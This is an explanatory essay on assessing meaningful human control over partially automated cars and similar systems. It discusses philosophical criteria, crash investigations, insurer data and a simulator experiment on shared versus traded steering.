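# How to assess meaningful human control over automated systems in everyday use

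## What meaningful human control is and what an assessor has to show

Meaningful human control requires an automated system to act on the reasons of the people it serves. It also requires at least one person to understand the system, be able to influence it and answer for what it does. Campaigners first proposed the idea for autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. An assessor has to find out whether a particular system meets these requirements when its actual users operate it.

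### A commuter and a row of vans

A commuter's car steers, accelerates and brakes while she watches the road with her hands resting on the wheel. On a narrow street with delivery vans along the kerb, the car keeps to the middle of its lane, as it does everywhere, and passes the vans with about forty centimetres to spare. She would have left a metre in case someone opened a door, but nobody does. She feels uneasy for a moment, does nothing, and is at work by nine.

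A standard from the engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brief emergency help. At Level 1 the car either steers or manages its speed, and at Level 2 it does both. Through Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. A Level 3 car drives itself under limited conditions, but the person must take over when it signals them to. A Level 4 car does not need a person to take over within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

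The commuter's car has Level 2, or partial, automation. She must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for the driving. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) call this a paradox in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, because the driver must stay as attentive as ever while having much less to do.

If instead a van door opens, the car hits it, and the van's driver breaks an arm, the law will probably hold the commuter liable. But she did not choose the forty centimetres, and she may not have known that the car makes no allowance for doors. The engineers did know, and the company's terms and conditions passed the responsibility to her. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes this as a typical danger of cars that people can drive either by hand or in automated mode. The maker knows the car's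 limits and disclaims responsibility, while the driver accepts responsibility and overestimates the car or herself. The result is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm. A court can still find someone liable, even if that person lacked the knowledge or the opportunity to prevent it.

### Tracking and tracing

The worry about such gaps first became acute over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The disarmament group Article 36 argued that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars took up the phrase "meaningful human control". The phrase includes "meaningful" because a person can be "in the loop" and still only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

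Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what such control requires. They started from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who sees every reason to go out and help a stranger but cannot do it fails the test of responding to reasons, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the test of ownership. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both tests to whole systems of people, machines and rules.

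Their tracking condition requires that a system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. These reasons include goals, plans, intentions, norms and values. A system tracks a reason if its behaviour would have changed appropriately had the reason, or the facts that bear on it, been different. A thermometer, for example, tracks the temperature of a room because the mercury would stand lower if the room were colder.

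This makes tracking harder to show than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The commuter could be misled in a similar way if the next street is wider and the car clears the vans there by a metre. She is satisfied, but the car has only kept to the middle of its lane again, and it would have done the same with children playing between the vans. Because one good pass is weak evidence, the assessor needs to observe mornings on which the reasons differ (people unloading, empty vans, a cyclist coming the other way) and check whether the car's behaviour differs with them.

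The tracing condition concerns people. Somewhere in the design or use of the system there must be at least one person who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects, given the role they occupy.

The same person has to meet both clauses. In the military version of the commuter's problem, the programmers know the weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because nobody both knows the limits and accepts responsibility. Tracing can also lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash and still be answerable for it because they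 chose to drink and drive.

A system can meet both conditions without being good. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful human control over the weapon, and that control is part of why the commander is guilty. So an assessor who finds that a car is under meaningful human control has not shown that the car is safe or that anyone should be allowed to drive it.

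### Four properties to look for

The two conditions do not specify what an engineer should build or what an assessor should inspect. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived four properties meant to fill that gap. The properties came from structured discussions among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers at Delft University of Technology, so they rest on argument, not on data about users.

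Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues begin with the domain in which the system operates. Carmakers already specify where a system can work, and the researchers want them to specify where it ought to work too. They call the result a moral operational design domain. The street with the vans might be within the car's technical limits because it has clear markings and low speeds, but still be outside the moral domain if the car cannot give room to people who may step out. The researchers concede that this boundary will stay blurred, because people disagree about values and nobody can fully quantify them.

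Next, people and machine need compatible representations of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. A mismatch is dangerous when a driver believes the car has control while the car's software treats the driver as having it. In a milder mismatch, the commuter assumes that the car registers vans as vans, with doors and people in them, when it may register them only as objects outside its lane.

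The third property is that people have both the ability and the authority to control the system. Authority is what the design permits someone to do, and ability is what that person can in fact do with the time, information and skill available. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, which one can write as

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

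Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or bear responsibility for one they have no authority to perform. The commuter has full authority, since she may turn the wheel whenever she likes. But if the car alerts her at the last second, or if months of supervising have weakened her driving skills, she no longer has the ability to match her authority, which violates this rule. A manager who approves every recommendation from a hiring program without examining it is in the same position.

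Finally, there must be explicit links between what the machine does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Whoever makes a morally weighty decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone looking back from an outcome should readily find the human decisions behind it. For example, somebody decided that the car would keep to the middle of the lane regardless of what stands at the kerb. An assessor should check whether that person considered van doors and whether anyone recorded the decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition. They want outsiders to be able to inspect tracing.

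They regard each of the four properties as necessary, so a system that entirely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. Having all four does not prove that a system is under such control. Each property also comes in degrees, so an assessor will rarely be able to record a simple yes or no.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition refers to human reasons but does not specify whose. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order these reasons on a scale of proximity, by how close they are to the system's behaviour. For a car, the closest reasons are intentions, such as steering a little to the left. Plans, such as getting to work by nine or arriving unhurt, are further away, and norms and values are further still. Distant reasons are usually more general, and they affect the car's behaviour through nearer ones.

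Different people tend to have reasons at different points on the scale. The driver's reasons are close to the action. Those of the maker, who decided how the car positions itself, are further from it, as are those of the regulator and the legislature that wrote the traffic rules. All of them can exert control in this sense, even if they never touch the car. A vehicle could therefore be under considerable human control with little human driving, provided it responds reliably to the reasons of the people further from the action.

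One person's reasons can also conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla with its Autopilot feature engaged failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. The driver wanted to leave the steering to the car, but he also wanted to arrive alive. The car responded to the nearer intention and could not detect that it was defeating the more distant one.

Which reasons should take priority is a question of value that recorded data cannot settle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should always obey the traffic rules and should sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but need not follow one driver's personal interpretation of either. On that view, the commuter's wish for a metre of clearance counts for more if other road users share it or if it protects the people in the vans than if it is only her habit. The assessor should list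 the relevant people and their reasons before collecting any data, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the reasons that the car happened to satisfy.

### Having control, exercising it and feeling it

Three things go by the name of control in everyday speech, and an assessor who runs them together will misread the evidence. A person *has* control if she could change the outcome in the time available. She *exercises* control when she acts on the system. *Perceived control* is her own sense of being in charge. Each can occur without the other two, even on one short street:

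| What happens beside the vans | Has control | Exercises it | Perceives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is alert and has room and time to steer away, but feels like a passenger and lets the car carry on | yes | no | no |
| A door opens, she wrenches the wheel too late to matter, and feels that the car has taken the decision from her | no | yes | no |
| Her hands rest on the turning wheel and she feels that she is driving, but her mind is elsewhere and she could not react in time | no | no | yes |

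Strictly speaking, the late, sudden turn of the wheel is only an attempt at control. It misleads because it will look like any other steering input in the car's data. The absence of an input is no easier to interpret, because the data look the same whether the driver judged forty centimetres to be enough or never looked up.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car in the 2016 crash would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. In a limited sense, then, he had control and did not exercise it. But a working brake only establishes that the driver had the authority to stop the car, and a driver who has stopped following the road may no longer have the ability to do so. To establish meaningful human control, the assessor has to show both that the brake worked and that the driver was able to use it when it was needed.

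Perceived control is the easiest of the three to measure, because assessors can ask people about it directly. George and colleagues had drivers in a simulator rate the statement "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. A high rating doesn't prove that a driver is able to control the vehicle, but the ratings are still useful. George and colleagues cite research in which people who feel that they did not cause an action are less ready to accept moral responsibility for its results. A commuter who feels like a passenger may stop regarding the car's actions as her own, and if nobody else in the chain regards them as theirs either, the tracing condition may not be met.

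### Is the concept too vague to test?

Many people who work on meaningful human control think the term is, or was, vague. Part of the vagueness was deliberate. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control*, written for Article 36, treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the concept together. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists their own proposals, which include predictable technology, accurate information for users, timely human intervention and mechanisms for accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, observe that governments agree only that human responsibility must remain. Some experts hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think proper planning beforehand can be enough.

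The philosopher Scott Robbins questions the phrase itself. His questions, summarised in CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, include which humans count, whether "meaningful" describes the control or the things people control, and whether people are supposed to control the training data, the inputs or the outputs. Two assessors who answered these questions differently could examine the same car, reach opposite verdicts and both be right under their own definitions.

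Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, accepts the framework of tracking and tracing but points out that reasons may not single out one best action, even when someone has weighed all of them. More room beside the vans means less room for the oncoming cyclist, and perhaps nothing makes seventy centimetres better than ninety. If several actions are equally defensible, it is unclear what it would mean to track the reasons. Kozlovski also notes that the tracing condition leaves largely open what counts as understanding. It may be enough for the commuter to know how her car usually behaves, or she may also need to know something of how it works inside.

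Defenders reasonably answer the charge of vagueness by saying that the framework leaves these matters open so that people can specify them for each setting. People should be able to expect different things from a care robot than from a car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose treating tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees. The four properties give assessors things to look for, and George and colleagues turned three of them into statements that drivers could rate. They call their results preliminary. The study had 24 participants from one university community, and the ratings measure only drivers' sense of control. Still, the concept can be tested to some extent, since it yields questions that drivers can answer after an overtaking manoeuvre. Suryana's (2026) Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making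 in Automated Vehicles*, continues this work.

The reply leaves some problems unsolved. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their properties do not answer the critical question of how much meaningful human control is enough in a given setting. Kozlovski's problem also remains, but an assessor can still ask whether the car stayed within the range of defensible actions, rather than whether it took the single correct one. The assessor cannot leave the standards undefined. For the commuter's street, someone has to decide beforehand which clearances are acceptable when people are unloading and what a driver must know about the car to count as understanding it, and that person must be named as responsible for the decision.

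## What hypothetical scenarios and crash investigations can and cannot show

The quickest way to assess the commuter's car is to imagine a van door opening on her street and work out who could do what in the next two seconds. Another established method is to work backwards from a crash in which someone was hurt. Both methods have exposed real faults in automated vehicles, but neither covers the mornings when she reaches work by nine without incident, which are nearly all of them.

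### Working through a truck platoon on paper

In a truck platoon, two or more trucks drive close behind one another and exchange data by radio, so the followers brake almost as soon as the leader does. The short gaps save fuel by reducing air resistance. In *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (2021), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues asked who would have meaningful human control over such a platoon.

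They began by listing everyone and everything able to influence it: the driver in front, the drivers behind, the automated driving systems and, further away, the designers and the operators of any control centre. They described the technical system's operational design domain, then set out each human task and asked whether a person could carry it out as conditions changed. Finally, they looked for situations in which a task would fall to someone unable to do it.

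The ENSEMBLE development project specified that, at its lowest level of platooning, the driver takes over when the system can't handle a situation, "as long it is safe and the driver can react in time". Calvert and colleagues compared this with earlier research in which drivers needed about six seconds on average to take over, and could need more than twenty to judge another vehicle's speed relative to their own. At 80 km/h, a lorry travels about 130 metres in six seconds. The trailer in front also blocks a following driver's view of the road ahead. If roadworks have removed the lane markings for a short stretch, the system may leave its operational design domain before it can warn anyone, in a place where an emergency stop would be an overreaction.

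The analysis produces a list of problems but no score. Calvert and colleagues conclude that the operating conditions and the drivers' roles need more work, and that naming a liable person does not solve the problem of control.

Scenario analysis works best on problems like this one. The specification makes the driver the fallback on condition that the driver can react in time. Before any lorry is on the road, anyone who knows the reaction times can see that this condition may not hold. Designers can still fix the problem cheaply at that stage.

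The weakness of hypothetical scenarios is that analysts have to take their data on drivers from other studies. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite takeover times ranging from two to 26 seconds. A driver at the fast end of that range might be able to manage a platoon that a driver at the slow end could not. A hypothetical scenario cannot show how many drivers are at each end after four hours on the motorway.

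### Turning a scenario into a number

Calvert and Mecacci (2020) went further in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* and calculated a score. They first broke the two conditions, tracking and tracing, into parts. For tracking, the parts are the people whose reasons matter and the reasons themselves, and they placed both on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of proximity. For tracing, the first part is knowledge and capacity, with knowledge coming from training and experience. The second is moral awareness, which means knowing both the accepted values and one's own role.

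They then chose a few of these parts and applied them to a simulated car overtaking a cyclist on a city street. It was a Level 4 car, so the example concerns a more automated vehicle than the commuter's. The score has a simple structure:

control = tracking + tracing  
tracking = safety + progress  
tracing = knowledge × capacity

Safety depends on the car's speed and its distance from the cyclist and from the centre line. Progress is higher when the car passes promptly and stays near its desired speed. Knowledge starts at 0.4 and rises towards 1 with every cyclist the car meets. Capacity falls with the number of bad experiences, which are overtakes where the cyclist moves into the car's path.

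The simulated car encountered the cyclist 200 times. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second and wobbled, partly at random. Once the car had begun to overtake, it never abandoned the manoeuvre. As the car gained experience, bad experiences became rarer and the control score rose.

Some of that rise is built into the formula, because the knowledge term grows with each encounter whatever the car or its designers have learned. With the published settings, capacity is also as high as 0.9 for a car that comes into conflict with the cyclist in one overtake out of ten, although each of those conflicts would be a collision unless the car took further action. The score also adds tracking to tracing, which fits badly with a theory in which both conditions are necessary. A system with 1.5 for tracking and 0 for tracing gets the same total as one with 1 for tracking and 0.5 for tracing.

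Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that their choice of addition and equal weights is arbitrary, and they warn readers not to make much of the absolute values. They leave out laws, norms and values as too complex to model. They also assume that the driver or the designers are aware of their role, so the score leaves out that half of the tracing condition.

Still, a written formula lets anyone see what the analyst assumed and change it, which is harder with a verbal scenario. In this simulation, the car adjusted its distance from the cyclist but kept to its desired speed of 12 metres per second, about 43 km/h. A designer who thinks a car should slow down beside a cyclist can see that these settings don't produce that behaviour. The model can't provide evidence that experience makes real people better supervisors, and after two hundred uneventful overtakes a driver might just as easily stop looking.

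### Three crashes and a verdict

Crash investigations at least start from something that happened. George and colleagues cite one assessment of meaningful human control that uses crashes, *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020). It covers the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, a March 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a crash in California two months later in which a Tesla hit a parked police car.

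The researchers reasoned that, to meet the tracking condition, a vehicle about to hit something should brake or swerve. All three vehicles failed the condition because none did so adequately. The Uber car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake, but its emergency braking was disabled.

To assess tracing, the researchers looked for one person who both understood the system and accepted responsibility. They thought drivers could be expected to know that they might be held responsible, but doubted that drivers understood how poorly people monitor automation. The makers knew the systems' limits, since they had published warnings about them, but used disclaimers to avoid responsibility. Nobody met both requirements, so the researchers concluded that none of the three vehicles was under meaningful human control.

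The diagnosis is plausible, and it matches the responsibility gap between the commuter and her car's maker. But on this reading of the tracking condition, almost any car that drives into a visible obstacle will fail, so choosing crashes as the test cases largely determines the result. The evidence about the drivers was also thin. Their state was unknown in both Tesla crashes, and for the police car the researchers had only police statements that the media had gathered. Most of the evidence that the drivers lacked the capacity to intervene came from laboratory research on other people.

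Calvert and colleagues nevertheless extend their conclusion to Levels 1 to 3 in general. Three well-publicised crashes are not enough to support that, particularly as the same paper reports that most accidents involving automated vehicles happen below 10 miles per hour and do little damage. The three cases show that a gap in control can occur on a public road, but they don't show how often the commuter drives with one. George and colleagues add that assessments made after a crash miss the moment-to-moment details of how driver and automation interact.

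### What investigators found in two Fords

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has far better access to evidence. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. Both happened at night in early 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles per hour hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at about 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone hit a stopped car and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of both. Investigators found no record that the driver or the car braked or steered before either impact.

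The investigators' most useful finding for an assessor concerns the driver monitoring system, the in-car sensors that estimate whether the driver is attentive. A timer triggered an alert when the driver looked away for too long, but a brief glance at the road reset it. The San Antonio driver, distracted by the vehicle's infotainment system, looked away repeatedly and only briefly looked back. The investigators also tested a similar car with a stand-in driver, who held a phone upright in the line of sight to the road. The system did not distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in the same line of sight, so the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without getting an alert.

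This finding applies well beyond the two crashes. If a glance resets the timer in one car, it does so in every car with the same design, even on trips when nothing goes wrong. Crash investigators can examine such a mechanism in detail, which a survey of satisfied drivers cannot do.

The NTSB's finding that both drivers relied too much on the automation is harder to apply to ordinary use, because overreliance is partly a habit and crash records are usually short. The San Antonio investigators could chart the driver's gaze over the last five seconds, which is too short a period to tell whether the driver always behaved that way. One of the car's transmitted data streams had ended about five and a half minutes before the crash.

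The Philadelphia crash also had several causes. The NTSB named impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed management properly with BlueCruise. This last finding is useful for tracing because it links the crash to a decision by the manufacturer as well as to the driver. But a single crash cannot show how much each factor mattered, or what the same driver would have done sober.

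Both reports also mention people who avoided the stopped cars. In San Antonio, a witness told the NTSB that she had changed lanes to get round the Honda and then, in her mirror, saw another vehicle hit it. In Philadelphia, a driver swerved past the two cars, lost control and struck the barriers further on. We know about these drivers only because someone behind them crashed. If the Ford drivers had also steered away in time, there would have been no investigation and no record that they had intervened successfully.

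### The Autopilot investigation and the recall

Patterns are easier to see across many crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half, for example because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be off.

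That left 467 crashes. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. In another 145 the car left the road where grip was poor, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering. NHTSA identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. In the crashes it analysed, most drivers braked or steered late or not at all. It also found 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

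This is strong evidence that inattention with Autopilot engaged contributes to serious crashes, but weaker evidence about how common such crashes are. Through its own data link, Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had fired, and NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. The NTSB says that Ford's data programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and concludes that the federal data on crashes with partial automation are probably incomplete.

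Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them software intended to keep drivers attentive. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. The agency was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the new software and about its own early test results. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA soon reported 20 crashes after the update.

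We can't judge whether 20 crashes is a lot without knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update, and whether they watched the road more closely afterwards. There could have been 20 crashes after the update whether the new software improved attention considerably or did nothing.

### The number missing from the crash file

The same gap affects any claim about what drivers were doing when they crashed. Suppose investigators find that drivers were looking away from the road in 80% of crashes with partial automation (an invented figure). To tell how dangerous looking away is, they would also need to know how often drivers look away when they don't crash.

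Suppose there are 100 crashes in 100,000 hours of driving, 80 while the driver was looking away and 20 while the driver was watching the road.

| | Drivers look away 30% of the time | Drivers look away 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes while looking away | 80 in 30,000 hours | 80 in 75,000 hours |
| Crashes while watching the road | 20 in 70,000 hours | 20 in 25,000 hours |
| Rate while looking away, per 1,000 hours | 2.67 | 1.07 |
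| Rate while watching, per 1,000 hours | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Ratio of the two rates | about 9 | about 1.3 |

In general, if *c* is the share of crashes in which the driver was looking away and *b* is the share of ordinary driving time spent looking away, then

relative risk = [*c* / (1 − *c*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

The crash file gives *c* but not *b*. If drivers also looked away 80% of the time in ordinary driving, the ratio would be exactly 1, and the crash figure would not show that looking away is linked to crashes. To get *b*, someone has to record where drivers look on trips that end without a crash.

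Even the right ratio would not prove that looking away caused the crashes. Drivers may look away more on empty motorways, where crashes are rare anyway, which would make looking away seem safer than it is. The comparison should therefore match crashes with uneventful driving on similar roads, at similar speeds and with the same automation engaged.

Studying only cases with bad outcomes can also hide what people contribute. Calvert, Johnsen and George describe a review of 100 shipping accidents in which Wróbel and colleagues considered what would have happened if the ships had been autonomous. The reviewers judged that groundings would have been less likely, but that the consequences of a grounding or fire would have been worse with no crew to respond. The exercise was reasonable, but all 100 cases were accidents that the crew had failed to prevent. To judge whether removing crews would reduce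 groundings overall, we would also need to know how many groundings crews prevent today, and prevented accidents are rarely reported.

### Hindsight and blame

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Crash analysis is prone to this hindsight bias. NHTSA's finding that a hazard was visible for five seconds is an important fact about the road, but the investigator identifies those seconds by counting back from the impact. After perhaps an hour in which the car had handled everything, the driver had no way of knowing that those seconds would matter. Assessors can reduce the bias by having reviewers judge recordings that stop before the outcome, with harmless episodes mixed in among the crashes.

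Hindsight is only one reason people blame the driver. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked participants to judge how responsible the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer were for a crash involving partial automation. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the driver had been less able to avoid the crash.

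The participants were members of the public reacting to hypothetical crashes, and professional investigators may do better. The NTSB, for example, criticised Ford as well as the drivers. But drivers may be no more lenient towards themselves than the public is. George and colleagues found that telling people beforehand that they were responsible seemed to be enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system's limitations may have prevented them from doing what they were responsible for. So neither public blame nor a driver's confession is evidence that the tracing condition holds. The assessor should establish what the driver could have done in the time available before asking anyone who was at fault.

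### Why insurers' figures don't settle it

Insurers, unlike crash investigators, have a record of all the insured cars that did not crash. In 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes in Nissan and BMW cars. This is better evidence on whether partial automation is a safety feature than any collection of individual crashes.

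A crash rate doesn't measure human control. Insurers generally know whether a car has partial automation but not whether it was on at the time, so their crash rates mix automated and manual driving. Even with perfect records of when it was on, a crash rate would still combine how often the automation makes a dangerous mistake with how often the driver fails to correct it.

A hypothetical car's automation makes 10 dangerous mistakes per million miles, and its drivers catch half of them, leaving five crashes. Another car's automation makes 500 such mistakes over the same distance, but its drivers catch 99% of them, which also leaves five crashes. An insurer would see two equally safe cars, though drivers of the first miss half the mistakes. If the maker of the first car halves the number of mistakes, the car's crash rate will fall even if drivers get somewhat worse at catching the ones that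 remain.

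## What laboratory experiments can and cannot show

We can only measure what share of a car's mistakes drivers catch if we know when the car makes them. Insurers rarely have that information, but an experimenter chooses when the car will go wrong. She can make a simulated car steer towards a motorcyclist, record how the driver responds, and repeat the failure two minutes later without hurting anyone.

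### The Delft simulator study

George and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on meaningful human control. Their 24 drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated road had one lane in each direction. The car held a constant 50 km/h, and the drivers had no pedals. Other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so the drivers repeatedly had to overtake while vehicles came towards them.

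After four practice runs, each driver completed one manual run and eight automated ones. Each run lasted about 103 seconds, and the experimental driving came to about 14 minutes per person. In every automated run, the automation failed without warning, following a path that led into the side of a motorcycle as if it had not detected the rider. The motorcycle's place in the traffic changed from run to run, so drivers could not learn where to expect it. But they knew from the instructions that the system was still in development, that its errors could lead to collisions and that they had to intervene.

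The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering:

- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time. The driver feels where the automation wants to go and can push against it.
- In traded control, the handover is all or nothing. Once the driver applies more than a small force, the automation gives up the steering completely. It returns gradually after the driver has applied less than that force for more than a second.

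Each driver drove four runs with each kind of steering, in random order. George and colleagues kept both kinds simple and left out features such as audible warnings, so the results do not apply to every car that shares or trades control with the driver.

### Comparing what drivers felt with what they did

After each automated run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the properties of meaningful human control: that the driver had sufficient control, that the car understood the driver's intentions, that the driver understood the car's behaviour, that the two were working towards the same goal, and that the driver felt responsible. The other two covered safety and trust. The researchers did not ask about the moral operational design domain because it was the same for both kinds of steering.

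Meanwhile, the simulator recorded the driver's reaction time, from the start of the automation's dangerous manoeuvre to the driver's first detectable response, and steering conflict, which is how hard the driver and the automation pushed against each other. It also recorded the driver's greatest steering force, how often the driver reversed the direction of steering, how jerky the car's path was, how often the driver took over and how far the car strayed from the automation's planned path. For the near misses, the researchers used time to collision, which is the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes course.

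Ratings are awkward to compare because some people give everything an eight. George and colleagues therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, which gives each driver a separate starting level:

rating = driver's own baseline + effect of the steering mode + sum of (slope × behavioural measure) + noise.

For example, a negative slope for steering conflict means that ratings tend to be lower in runs with more conflict, after adjusting for the steering mode, the other measures and each driver's tendency to rate high or low.

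Before looking at the results, the researchers had predicted 15 links between ratings and behaviour.

| Statement | What should go with a higher rating | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Faster reactions, less steering force, fewer reversals, a smoother path, more time to collision | Slower reactions; no evidence for the other four |
| The car understood me | Less steering conflict, fewer takeovers | Less conflict; no evidence for takeovers |
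| I understood the car | Less conflict, fewer reversals | No evidence for either |
| We were working together | Less conflict, less steering force, fewer reversals, fewer takeovers | No evidence for any |
| I felt responsible | More takeovers, a path further from the automation's | No evidence for either |

Only one prediction held. Drivers felt less understood in runs with more steering conflict (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Slower reactions went with a stronger sense of sufficient control, a statistically significant link (slope 0.24, p = 0.014) but the opposite of the one predicted.

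With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 0.75 significant results on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one such result would be about 54%. A strict correction for this would require p to be below about 0.003, which the finding on conflict meets but the finding on reaction time does not. The 13 predictions without support may still be true, because 24 drivers are too few to detect weak relationships.

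The confirmed result is also a reason to be cautious about ratings. Drivers felt understood when the wheel resisted them less, even though, as George and colleagues point out, the simulated car followed a fixed path and could not respond to anyone's intentions. A manufacturer could therefore raise the score for "understood my intentions" by reducing the wheel's resistance, without making the car track the driver's reasons any better.

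If the reaction-time result holds up in a larger study, it will be more troubling, because the drivers who felt most in control would be slower to prevent a collision. George and colleagues consider complacency as an explanation but doubt it, because shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. That comparison does not rule out complacency, because the model had already separated the effect of the steering mode, and drivers could still grow complacent within either mode. The researchers also suggest that drivers who react late have to make a bigger correction, which may make them feel more in control.

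### Shared steering against all-or-nothing handover

The two kinds of steering produced clearer differences than the ratings did. With shared steering, drivers reacted faster, used less peak force, took over more often and had more time left before a collision. George and colleagues had predicted all four differences, but they found no evidence for four others they had predicted, in conflict, reversals, smoothness and distance from the planned path.

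Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. They timed reactions until driver and automation began to push against each other with shared steering, but until the automation gave up its authority with traded control. They also defined takeovers differently in each mode. They defined time to collision the same way in both, which makes it the fairer comparison, though the difference between modes was smaller and less certain on that measure (0.35 standard deviations, p = 0.03).

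In an exploratory analysis, drivers also rated shared steering higher for control, for understanding the car, for working together, and for safety and trust. Their sense of responsibility was high with both kinds of steering.

At the end, drivers described in writing when they had and had not felt things such as being in control, understood or responsible. They felt more in control when overriding was easy and they always had access to the steering, and less in control when forces went against their intentions. Some felt less responsible on straight roads or in light traffic, which is relevant to commuters whose journeys are mostly uneventful.

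Two researchers independently checked these answers for 57 factors and agreed on 38 (66.67%). Cohen's kappa, which compares agreement with what chance would produce, was −0.1993, meaning they agreed less often than expected by chance. Both had marked more than 80% of the factors as present, so random marking at those rates would have produced agreement about 72% of the time. Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted by such lopsided data, was 0.5385.

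George and colleagues prefer AC1 because the coders never both marked a factor absent. That is reasonable, but joint absences were unlikely from the start, since a factor was listed only if somebody had already noticed it in the answers. The coders discussed their disagreements and settled on 47 factors. An assessor can use these factors as ideas for interview questions, but they don't show how common each experience is.

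### A recipe for the next experiment

George and colleagues name several limits of their experiment. People in a simulator may take risks they would avoid on a road and feel safer than they should. Drivers had no control over speed, and the experiment considered only the driver, not makers, regulators or other road users. One statement cannot capture everything that responsibility or control involves. The sessions were also too short to show how people adapt.

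The researchers offer their procedure to others as six steps. An assessor could apply them to the commuter's car and the vans as follows.

1. Find a situation in which the person's reasons and the automation's behaviour may conflict. She wants to leave room for an opening door, and the car keeps to the middle of its lane.
2. Decide which properties of meaningful human control matter there. Compatible representations and the ability to control the car are obvious candidates.
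3. Turn those properties into statements to rate after each run and open questions for the end.
4. Choose objective measures, such as the clearance from the vans, and predict how each will relate to the ratings.
5. Run the experiment and analyse the data.
6. If the written answers point to something the measures missed, revise the measures or the questions.

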